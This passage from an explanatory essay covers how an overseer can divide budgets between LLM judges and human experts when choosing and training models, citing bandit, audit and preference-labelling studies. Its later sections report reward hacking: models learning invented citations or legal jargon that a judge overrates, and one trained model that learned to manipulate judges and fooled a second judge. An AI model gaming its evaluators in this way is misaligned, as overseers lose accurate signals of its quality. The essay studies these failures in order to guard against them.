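The remaining standard deviation is about 1.9 points. With the medical judge and physicians, the figures are:

| Ratings of each candidate | Total cost | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5.00 points |
| 2,000 judge scores | $400 | 2.19 points |
| 10,000 judge scores | $2,000 | 1.93 points |
| Unlimited judge scores | – | 1.86 points |
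| 350 physician labels | $14,000 | 2.59 points |
| 10,000 judge scores and 300 physician labels | $14,000 | 1.60 points |

The first $400 of judge scores provides most of the reduction in uncertainty, and after $2,000 only physicians can reduce it much further. Whether their scores are worth buying depends on the gap between the candidates. If unlimited judge scores put one candidate 6 points ahead, the other has a 0.3% chance of being better, and perfect information is worth less than $100 at the release example's value of $50,000 a point. If the gap is 1 point, the chance is 32% and perfect information is worth about $19,000.

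### Using the cheap source to rule out weak candidates

Engineers face the same choice when they search thousands of designs with a fast simulator and a slow one. Many of their methods use a *Gaussian process*, which represents uncertainty about an unknown function by treating its values at any set of points as jointly normal. It models nearby points as having similar values, so after a few measurements it gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point, including untested ones.

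Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the cheap source is never wrong by more than a known amount, ζ. Their method, MF-GP-UCB, repeats three steps:

1. For each source, calculate a ceiling on every candidate's true value. This is the source's estimate plus its margin of error, plus ζ if the source is the cheap one.
2. Keep the lower of each candidate's two ceilings, and pick the candidate whose ceiling is highest.
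3. Measure that candidate with the cheap source if the cheap source's margin of error there is still above a threshold. Otherwise, use the expensive source.

Suppose ζ is 3 points and a judge has scored three candidates at 84, 82 and 74, each with a margin of 0.5. Their ceilings are 87.5, 85.5 and 77.5. The judge's margin is already small, so the method sends the first candidate to experts. If they score it at 83 with a margin of 1.5, its ceiling drops to 84.5 and the second candidate is next. The third gets no expert labels because its ceiling is well below the first candidate's score. More judge scores wouldn't help choose between the first two, because even if the overseer knew the judge's average for a candidate exactly, the true value could still lie anywhere within 3 points of it.

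Kandasamy and colleagues prove that their method, MF-GP-UCB, takes most of its expensive measurements on candidates whose cheap score is within a little more than ζ of the best true value. The more accurate the cheap source, the fewer such candidates there are. In their tests on standard mathematical functions, a simpler method that searched with the cheap source and then checked the best candidates with the expensive one often got stuck near the cheap source's optimum, which was not the true one. MF-GP-UCB avoided this, but gained nothing when the cheap source cost half as much as the expensive one. When the cheap source was the exact negative of the true function, MF-GP-UCB did worse than methods that ignored the cheap source, though it eventually recovered.

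The weak point is ζ, the assumed limit on the cheap judge's error, which nobody knows in practice. Kandasamy and colleagues start with a small value, 1% of the range of the first measurements. When an expensive measurement shows a larger error, they reset ζ to twice that error. This works for candidates that the judge overrates, because experts look at those, but it can fail for candidates that the judge underrates. Suppose the best candidate's true value is 85 but the judge gives it 77. A ζ of 3 puts its ceiling at about 80, so it loses to a rival that experts have confirmed at 82, and experts never evaluate it.

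Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. They argue that a single bound is too cautious when errors vary between candidates, and that MF-GP-UCB wastes information by modeling each source separately, since one source reveals something about the other. They model the expensive source as a multiple of the cheap one plus a remainder, and learn both from data. Their method still comes with a guarantee on how far its choice falls short of the best. The overseer no longer has to supply a bound, but needs enough expert labels to learn how the two sources are related.

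### Buying the measurement with the greatest expected gain

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, also do without a bound. They write each source's average rating of a candidate as

rating = true value + the source's deviation on that candidate

and give the true value and each deviation its own Gaussian process. A deviation can be large for some candidates and small for others, and the model learns its size from the measurements. Because everything sits in one model, a measurement from any source updates the estimates for all of them.

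The method then buys the measurement with the highest *knowledge gradient* per unit of cost:

(expected value of the best estimate after the measurement − best estimate now) / price

In the two-candidate example, $40 buys either 200 judge scores or one physician label on each candidate. At the start, the judge scores would improve the expected quality of the chosen system by 1.4 points and the physician labels by 0.2. If the candidates still appear equally good after 10,000 judge scores each, either purchase would add about 0.03 points, and from then on physician labels are the better purchase. But if one candidate is a point ahead by then, a single pair of labels has almost no value under the rule, so the overseer has to estimate the value of whole batches, as in the release example.

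The model can also handle sources that err together, such as simulations built on the same equations. Poloczek and colleagues add a deviation that all the sources in a group share. They note that lab workers with similar training may also make similar mistakes. For an overseer, the groups might be judges from one developer or physicians who follow the same guidelines. Suppose a second judge in the two-candidate example is as biased as the first. Unlimited scores from both leave an uncertainty of 1.4 points if their biases are independent, and 1.6 points if the biases have a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, adding more such judges cannot reduce the uncertainty below 1.2 points.

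The largest test involved setting stock levels for eight components to maximise a company's daily profit. The cheapest of three simulations cost 0.5 units a run and was noticeably biased, while the most expensive cost 17.1. The method mostly used the cheapest simulation and switched to a better one after 60 to 80 steps. It spent 54.6 units, 6.3% of what a rival method needed for a similar result. Those figures exclude the initial data, which included 20 runs of each simulation and cost about 430 units. With that data counted for both methods, the method cost about 37% as much as its rival.

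### Why judge scores alone can fail

A known bound on the judge's bias, or a belief about its likely size, lets the overseer drop candidates without asking an expert. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that without any such assumption, no number of judge scores is enough to identify the best system.

The proof uses two systems whose outputs the judge scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For one system, the expert scores are 0.2 when the judge gives 0 and 1.0 when it gives 1, for an average of 0.6. For the other, they are 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. Swapping the two systems changes which one is better, but the distribution of the judge's scores stays the same. Any rule that uses only those scores must therefore choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two arrangements.

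A plain average of expert labels on cases picked by judge score is misleading for a single system, and it can also reverse the ranking of two. In another of their examples, the first system's true average is 0.50 and the second's is 0.625. If experts review every output that the judge scores above 0.5 and 10% of the rest, the reviewed outputs average 0.70 for the first system and 0.32 for the second, so the worse system appears far better.

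### Audits and a rule for stopping

Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB, keeps a corrected estimate for each system, weighting each audited residual by the inverse of its chance of being audited. In each round, it runs two systems on new cases, the leader (the system with the highest estimate) and the challenger (the one with the highest upper confidence limit among the rest). The judge scores both outputs, and the algorithm decides at random whether to request an audit of each, with a probability that can depend on the judge's score but never falls below a set minimum. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, every system gets an extra case, so a few unlucky results can't permanently rule out the best one.

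PP-LUCB stops when the leader's lower limit is above every other system's upper limit. An overseer who checks ordinary 95% intervals after every round will eventually stop because of chance, so PP-LUCB uses wider intervals that hold across all rounds simultaneously. Ao and colleagues prove that, if one system is better than all the others, the algorithm eventually stops and picks it with at least the chosen probability.

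PP-LUCB can take a very long time to stop. In simulations with four systems whose success rates were 70%, 65%, 55% and 50%, none of 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 evaluations. The intervals were still about 11 units wide on average, even though scores can only lie between 0 and 1. They are this wide because they allow for the worst case, in which every audited residual is as large as possible and is multiplied by 20, the largest weight possible with a 5% minimum audit rate. By the paper's formula, separating the top two systems would take tens of millions of evaluations of each. Yet the leader after 2,000 evaluations was on average only 1.3 points worse than the best system. An overseer who can accept a small loss would therefore do better to set a tolerance than to wait until the best system is proven.

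Another experiment used the same four systems with tighter intervals and accepted any system within 5 points of the best. It also gave the experts limited time. An audit took five units of time if the output was a failure and one if it was a success. The table gives the number of runs, out of 200, that reached a decision within 20,000 outputs:

| Outputs per unit of time | Experts | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
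|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 | 199 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 | 16 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 169 |

Every run that reached a decision picked an acceptable system. When a single expert had to audit every output and outputs arrived quickly, no run reached a decision, because the queue grew faster than the expert could clear it. An overseer therefore has to set an audit rate that fits both the experts' working hours and the budget.

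### One expert reference for several systems

Sometimes a single piece of expert work can score every candidate. If a physician records the correct diagnosis for a case, the overseer can check any number of systems' diagnoses against it. Ao and colleagues call this a shared reference. In a simple two-system example, they prove that sharing saves a fraction

reference price / (2 × (reference price + price of running and judging one output))

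of the cost, which approaches one half as references get more expensive. At $20 and $0.10, it is 49.8%. Sharing can make a study worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be. When the judge put one candidate a point ahead, having physicians label 300 answers from each would have cost $12,000 and been worth only about $6,800. With 300 shared references of equal precision, the study would cost $6,000.

Neither a physician's rating of one answer nor a preference between two answers can serve as a shared reference, because each applies only to the answers judged.

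Ao and colleagues built a second algorithm for shared references, which chooses which systems to run together on a case and then uses the judge's scores to set the probability of obtaining the reference. They simulated three systems with success rates of 60%, 57% and 54%, at a cost of 1 unit per output and 10 per reference. The algorithm spent 4,585 units on average, compared with 5,145 for a version that ran one system at a time. When the systems tended to succeed and fail on the same cases, the averages were 2,287 and 5,176. Unlike correlation between judges' errors, this correlation helps, because it makes the difference between two systems' results vary less from case to case. Running all three systems on every case was slightly cheaper still. The benefit of sharing grows with the number of candidates. With 128 systems, it cut the average cost from about 61,000 units to 7,900.

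The algorithm can fail badly if the true pattern of results is missing from the list of possible patterns that the overseer has to write in advance. It stops when all the listed patterns that still fit the data have the same best system. In one test, the researchers shifted success rates on different kinds of cases by 2.5 points without changing any system's average, so that no listed pattern was correct. The algorithm then chose the wrong system in 433 of 1,000 runs, although the target was at most 50. A more cautious method, which needs no list but requires a reference for every case, chose wrongly once in 90,000 runs.

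#### Tests on real tasks

Ao and colleagues also tested reference sharing on 385 questions from bank customers, each with one correct category out of 77. The four candidates were two models, Fable and Astra, each with two prompts, and their accuracy ranged from 86% to 95%. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the questions, so labelling those could not change the comparison. Finding a candidate within 1 percentage point of the best took 222 labels on average with random labelling. Choosing at random from only the 47 disputed questions reduced this to 28, and choosing among them adaptively, using the models' confidence scores, reduced it to 24.

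Nearly all of the saving came from comparing the candidates' answers with each other, which costs nothing once the answers exist. This comparison works because the answers are categories. Free-text medical answers are rarely identical, so an overseer would first have to decide which ones mean the same thing. The result also covers only those 385 questions, and a candidate's lead on new questions would be less certain.

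Judge scores helped little in the other test, which used published human preferences between six chatbots on MT-Bench. A rule that ignored the judge needed 1,133 human judgments to find a chatbot within 5 points of the best. Adding judge scores to the same rule cut the total cost by 3.06%. A rule that used the scores to reduce the variance of the estimates, as an overseer would when measuring, cost 36% more than the rule that ignored the judge. It used human labels where the judge was unreliable, even when the comparison was already settled.

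### Choosing the judge itself

An overseer can treat judges as the candidates and look for the one that agrees best with people. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and settings. They tested every judge on 400 chatbot comparisons that people had already rated, then the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 comparisons, and finally the best 400 judges on 3,548 comparisons. They ranked the judges by price as well as by agreement. The cheaper tests use a smaller sample, so their errors shrink as comparisons are added, whereas a judge's bias does not.

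The search cost about $2,000, compared with an estimated $2 million using the methods behind two popular leaderboards. Testing in stages cut the number of judgments by about 70%, which accounts for only part of the difference. Most of the saving came from scoring judges on individual human preferences instead of having every judge rank a whole set of models, as the leaderboard methods do. The $2,000 excludes the human ratings, which already existed. At the medical example's prices, 3,548 physician labels would cost about $71,000.

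On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large judge agreed with people 49% of the time. An established judge setup agreed 50% of the time but cost two and a half times as much, so the search found a cheaper judge of about the same quality. Guessing would have agreed 33% of the time, because ties counted as a third option. Salinas and colleagues warn that choosing judges by agreement and price might worsen biases they didn't measure, such as a preference for long answers. They did check for a preference based on the order of the answers, and judges that agreed more with people had less of it.

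### What carries over from engineering

Engineers often work with expensive approximations, so much of their theory is about how to ration them. By contrast, an overseer can buy 2,000 judge scores on each of ten candidates for $2,000, the price of 100 physician labels, so for most overseers, how they allocate expert labels matters far more than how they allocate judge scores.

Gaussian processes also rely on similar candidates performing similarly. That is reasonable for stock levels, and perhaps for successive versions of one model, but there is no obvious way to measure how similar models from different developers are. Using human ratings is less of a problem. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, tuned an automated vehicle's driving style using people's choices between pairs of drives as the expensive source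 and a numerical performance measure as the cheap one. Combining the two greatly reduced the number of drives people had to compare.

The biggest difference is where the errors come from. A wing simulator gets the airflow wrong because its equations are simplified, whereas a language-model judge and the systems it scores have often learned from much of the same text. The studies of shared errors described earlier found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. It is therefore a mistake to assume, as Poloczek and colleagues do by default, that a source's deviations are centred on zero for every candidate. The overseer could instead let the expected deviation depend on how similar the candidate is to the judge.

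Searching through many candidates makes this worse, because the judge tends to overrate the winner. Among ten equally good candidates, if the judge's biases have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer is overrated by about 3 points on average. Experts will discover this when they check the winner, but they will miss a better model from another developer if the overseer dropped it in the first round because the judge scored it too low. To guard against that, the overseer can have experts label some outputs from at least one candidate per developer, whatever the judge's ranking. With 200 physician labels per developer, at a cost of $4,000 per developer, the overseer would usually detect an 8-point difference between the judge's biases for two developers.

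## Dividing labels between judges and humans in training

An overseer who picks the candidate with the highest judge score out of ten tends to pick one that the judge overrates. Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, on single answers instead of whole systems, and each round changes what the model writes next. The overseer still has to divide the budget between experts and judges, but in training the value of a label depends on what the model learns from it.

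### How a label changes a model

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer adjusts a model to make it more likely to produce a set of example answers. The developer uses labels to choose which answers are good enough to include.

Other methods learn from *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A *reward model* learns to give every answer a score, *s*, so that the following rule fits the labels as closely as possible:

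logarithm of the odds that A beats B = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. An automated judge can also supply the scores directly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It scores an answer by the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, multiplied by a constant. Fitting the labels then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

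This rule uses only the differences between scores, so a judge that marks every answer one point too high does no harm, although it would make a raw average one point too high. Other judge errors are harder to correct in training than in measurement. The corrected estimate subtracts the judge's average error after the scores are in, but no subtraction can undo what a model has learned from wrong labels.

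The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern, which a judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show. If a judge agrees with experts on 80% of pairs and picks the worse answer at random in the other 20%, its labels still push the model in the right direction, at 60% of full strength on average (80% minus 20%). When each label carries only a little information, the model needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many of these labels to learn the same thing. That is still far cheaper than using experts if a judge's label costs a two-hundredth of an expert's. But if the 20% of errors all come from choosing a long answer over a better short one, the model learns to write long answers, and buying more labels reinforces this.

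### Weak labels first, good labels after

Mallen and Belrose (2024) first mapped this tradeoff in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on yes/no versions of questions about science, reading comprehension and common sense. Good labels were the datasets' own correct answers, and weak labels came from a much smaller model. The notional prices were $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a weak one. The model trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

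Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less. A mixture was best from $256 to $512, and only good labels from $1,024. Weak labels are right often enough to move the model in the right direction, but eventually more of them add little. Good labels can then improve it further. An overseer who can afford enough good labels to train the model fully doesn't need the weak ones.

The best results on three of the datasets show how the money divides:

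| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Even when nine in ten labels are weak, about half the money pays for the good ones. The budget thresholds also rise with the price of a label. If a good label cost $20 and a weak one $2, the overseer would need a budget of about $20,000 before buying only good labels made sense.

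The thresholds also depend on the models. Mixing helps less when the weak labels are better, because they achieve more alone. Larger models need fewer good labels. A few hundred were enough to draw out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on a general-knowledge test, but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten good examples, the fewest its developer's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels helped it. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of larger models may do best to buy fewer labels and pay more for each. But these questions had known answers, which a large model may need only a few examples to recognise, whereas judging a treatment plan may require knowledge the model lacks.

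Later studies have examined other ways to divide a training budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out the theory of dividing it between correct answers and human preferences over AI outputs. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) divided labelled examples between supervised fine-tuning and the later stage that uses preferences or rewards. The exact split mattered little on most tasks, where 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave results within 10% of the best. Wang and colleagues also estimated that the computing for training costs at most 0.03 cents an example, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human label, so the main question is who supplies the labels.

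### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and synthetic preference pairs bought for the same money. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and a larger model chose the better answer, which cost 1 cent a pair for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

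One study trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each data source with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also on $13,000 of human data. Another model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. The benefit of synthetic data came mostly from the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Adding more could even do harm, as when one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget.

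Human data never beat synthetic data at the same price. $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but didn't match it on summaries for any of them. A small amount of human data could make a model worse. Training Qwen 2.5 on $300 of human-labelled summaries cut its win rate from 41% to 20%, and the model needed nearly $8,000 of data to recover.

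Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the gains from synthetic data levelled off because one model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. A panel of judges that share errors has a similar limit. The judge's 32 votes on each pair accounted for nearly 99% of the cost of the helpfulness data, yet a single vote would have matched the majority 92% of the time. Repeated votes remove only random errors, which training tolerates fairly well, so most of that spending probably had little benefit.

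The human sources also differed widely. One dataset used votes on Reddit comments as a proxy for preferences, and training on it made every model worse. Another came from annotators who followed explicit guidelines, and training on it kept improving the models as the budget grew.

### Why mixing helped in one study and failed in another

Banerjee and colleagues also mixed human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better source alone. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, by contrast, mixing was the best use of a medium-sized budget.

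Mallen and Belrose finished training on the weak labels before starting on the good ones, so that the good labels could correct what the model had learned from the weak ones. Banerjee and colleagues combined both sources in a single run. For helpfulness, spending 95% of the budget on human data meant using 9,500 human pairs alongside about 64,000 synthetic ones.

The tasks also differed. Yes/no questions have correct answers, and the human and synthetic labels covered the same kind of question. The human and synthetic pairs had different prompts and answers, so mixing them combined two styles of writing as well as two sources of judgment.

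The human labels in the second study did not come from experts. Crowdworkers and other raters often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and an earlier project found that raters agreed on 63% of pairs in helpfulness data of this kind. A language model, rather than experts, scored the results, and it may favour writing that another model selected, because automated judges tend to make the same errors. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the two researchers agreed on only 60% of the summary comparisons.

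Label quality seems the most likely explanation for the summarization result. Adding human labels probably won't correct a model if they are no better than the synthetic ones it already has. To test this, researchers could collect judge and expert labels for the same prompts and answers. They could then train copies of the same model at several budgets, with the labels shuffled together, the judge's first, or the experts' first. Experts would compare the models' outputs without knowing which model wrote each one. If combining the labels helped only when the judge's came first, training order would explain the conflict. Label quality would explain it if combining them helped in any order with experts' labels but not with crowdworkers'.

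### Sending the hard pairs to people

It also matters which pairs people label. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues proposed routing each preference pair to either a person or a model, instead of dividing the pairs at random. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method that finds the pairs a model has probably mislabelled:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
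2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it learned from. A label that breaks the general pattern ends up near the bottom.
3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, and people label the pairs just above those.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the pairs near the top of the ranking. The process then starts again from the second step.

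On a set of chatbot conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the resulting labels and measured how often their answers beat those of the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
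| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Having humans label a random selection helped only a little, which may be another reason why mixing failed for Banerjee and colleagues. The targeted method did better than having humans label every pair, perhaps because it left out some of the doubtful ones. But it did need people, since the reward model's accuracy was still about 75% after five rounds of relabelling the conversations without human help.

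The ranking can only reveal labeling errors that don't fit the pattern the reward model has learned. If GPT-4o always preferred answers with invented citations, the reward model would learn this preference and rank those pairs near the top, where Xu and colleagues have people check only a sample of less than 0.1% of the data. A larger random sample would protect against consistent errors, as the minimum audit rate does for measurement.

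Human labels can also guide the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used them this way to build a dataset of 26 million pairs. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Judges that were shown similar pairs people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than judges that were not. In another test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement.

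The same project measured how much more the reward model improved when annotators worked more carefully. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. The improvement rose to 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each case, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI tools. An overseer may therefore gain more by giving experts time to check facts than by asking them for more labels.

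### Paying experts to write the rubric

An automated judge can use a question's rubric to mark every answer the model gives to it, whereas a label on one answer becomes less useful once the model stops writing similar answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small example with 402 prompts and an average of seven expert-curated criteria for each. Over 50 training steps, a judge marked about 12,800 answers for $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. At $20 an answer, having physicians mark them would have cost $256,000.

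Judges are also more reliable when they apply expert criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites a check on about 61,000 medical verdicts, in which GPT-4.1 applied physicians' criteria at least as consistently as the average physician in five of seven areas. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges gained the most. Using one generic list of criteria for all prompts worked less well because it missed what each question required.

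Models can draft rubrics too, but *RubricRAG* (2026) found that they miss detailed clinical criteria that people include. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, tested how much this matters in training. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for 7,034 medical questions, and physicians revised them until two agreed. The researchers then distilled the revised rubrics into 119 general principles, such as how to describe a possible emergency without causing alarm, and used a model to turn these into criteria for new questions. They trained a small Qwen model on each version:

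| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, all | HealthBench, hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| Model drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| From the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| From the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model's draft rubrics produced most of the gain on HealthBench's hard questions. Physicians' revisions to the rubrics added another 4 points across all questions, but the model trained on the revised rubrics scored lower on a separate test of safety and ethics. General principles did about as well as the revised rubrics and could cover new questions without more work from physicians, so experts may be most useful for writing rules that apply to many cases.

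At $24 an hour, the physicians' work cost $15,173, or $2.16 a question. That paid for less than five and a half minutes on each question, split between at least two physicians. At an oncologist's $500 an hour, the same work would cost $316,000. Lyu and colleagues stopped training once performance levelled off, typically within 20 steps, which gave the model little time to find gaps in the rubrics.

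### How training moves outputs towards the judge's errors

Longer training favours whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a medical judge scores answers out of ten. Good answers, 80% of the total, get 8. Ordinary bad answers, 18%, get 4. The other 2% are bad answers that cite invented studies, and the judge gives them 10. Suppose also that training multiplies an answer's relative frequency by a fixed factor for each point it scores. As training continues, the factor grows:

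| Factor per point | Judge's average score | Share that physicians pass | Correlation of judge and physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 7.3 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | 8.0 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 81% | −0.94 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 29% | −1.00 |

Training first removes the ordinary bad answers, which the judge recognises, and the model improves. Answers with invented citations then become more common, reaching 71% of all answers in the last row. The judge's average score rises throughout. A pilot before training would have given an excellent ρ² of 0.74, because it would have measured the judge on answers that training was about to make rare.

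The turning point comes where the correlation reaches zero. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give the reason. To a first approximation, one step of training changes the expert's average score by

step size × covariance of the judge's and the expert's scores

with both measured on the model's current answers to the same prompt. While the covariance is positive, pleasing the judge also pleases the expert. Once it turns negative, further training on the judge's scores makes the model worse.

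Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When the researchers optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model, the large one's score first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers had moved from the original model's, and then fell.

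Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of labels, *M*. Leaving out smaller terms, they prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed about

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers. The proof treats training as a choice among random candidates. The best of *m* candidates is typically about σ√(2 log *m*) better than average. Moving a distance *K* resembles picking the best of e<sup>*K*</sup> answers, while *M* comparisons can reveal something about at most 2*M* answers. A developer should therefore stop when *K* reaches roughly log *M*, because the labels can't support a longer search.

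Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 raises this limit by only 15%. The formula closely fitted the results of tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. Random errors in the labels didn't change the formula's form. The theorem applies only if the developer chooses all the comparisons before knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it doesn't limit what a developer can gain by labelling new answers during training.

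More recent experiments show that a judge's high initial agreement with a stronger judge doesn't mean it will stay reliable when models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained models against the small judges. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, most models eventually earned the highest possible score from their training judge while the large judge's scores fell. Larger training judges only delayed this. Rubrics raised one judge's agreement with the large judge from 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they didn't prevent the decline.

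A judge that did reason before scoring had almost the same agreement, 0.89, and models trained on it also earned high scores from the large judge. But the researchers read one such model's answers and found that it had learned to manipulate judges instead of answering well. Its answers also fooled a different judge from the same developer on a public benchmark, where it outscored several much stronger models in creative writing.

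A second judge is therefore an incomplete safeguard. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) rescored its results with two judges from other model families, neither of which was given the training rubric, and the gains remained. That makes it less likely that the trained model had exploited quirks of one judge, but it can't rule out errors that all the judges share.

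When a reward measures only appearances, training may never bring the expected improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model earned rewards for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Its reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of its true performance stayed near zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern even with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The pattern sometimes appears before the model has seen all the training data once.

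### Saving expert labels for later rounds

An overseer learns more per label about the errors that training exploits by buying labels during training rather than before it. In the example with invented citations, finding ten cases of the problem before training requires physicians to label about 500 answers, which costs $10,000. At the second row of the table, when the model is at its best, they need to label about 170 answers, for $3,400. By the third row they need to label only 55, for $1,100, but the model has already become worse.

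Ye and Benton tested a method that collects expert feedback in rounds. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A copy of each model served as the cheap judge, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the expert. Every few hundred steps, the expert reviewed new answers, the judge learned from the expert's comments, and training continued with the updated judge.

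For the stories, scoring every answer with the expert took about 150,000 reviews. Training on the original judge alone produced only 8% as much improvement. The cheapest version of the new method produced about 80% as much with roughly 7,500 reviews, 3,000 at the start and the rest in three later rounds. At $20 a review, that would cost $150,000 instead of $3 million. A version with 50,000 reviews matched the improvement from full expert scoring. For the research plans, the method matched full expert scoring with a tenth of the reviews. These results come from only one or two runs of each method, and human experts may be less consistent than a model.

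The correlation between judge and expert fell during training, as in the invented example, and fresh feedback raised it again. Written comments were much more useful than scores alone. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of every update. Changing the judge's instructions was cheaper than retraining it but achieved at most 35% of the improvement on the stories. Ye and Benton also tried choosing which answers to show in those instructions by how uncertain or wrong the judge was, but this worked no better than choosing them at random. The gains from targeting in Xu and colleagues' experiment may therefore not carry over to every method.

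Xu and colleagues found that collecting human labels in rounds gave up to 4.2% higher accuracy than collecting the same number all at once. Splitting the labels into many small rounds brought no clear further benefit. Their pairs stayed the same throughout, so the advantage of rounds should be larger when the model keeps producing new kinds of answers.

In Ye and Benton's cheapest schedule, 40% of the expert reviews came before training and 60% during it. This split is a reasonable starting point, although nobody has shown that it is the best. The overseer also needs some labels to tell when to stop. In the invented example, detecting the fall from 91% to 81% with 80% probability takes about 185 physician labels at each of the two stages, or $7,400 in total. The mean-residual test for a changed model can also help the overseer tell when to stop. Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse,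 so the developer should save a copy of the model at every check and return to the last good copy before updating the judge.

As in measurement, the labels used to check the finished model should be separate from those used to train the judge. In the medical example, an overseer with $100,000 for 5,000 physician labels might use 1,800 before training and 2,700 during it, and save the last 500 to grade answers from the final version. With those 500, the overseer could estimate the final version's pass rate to within about 3 percentage points if the true rate is 91%.
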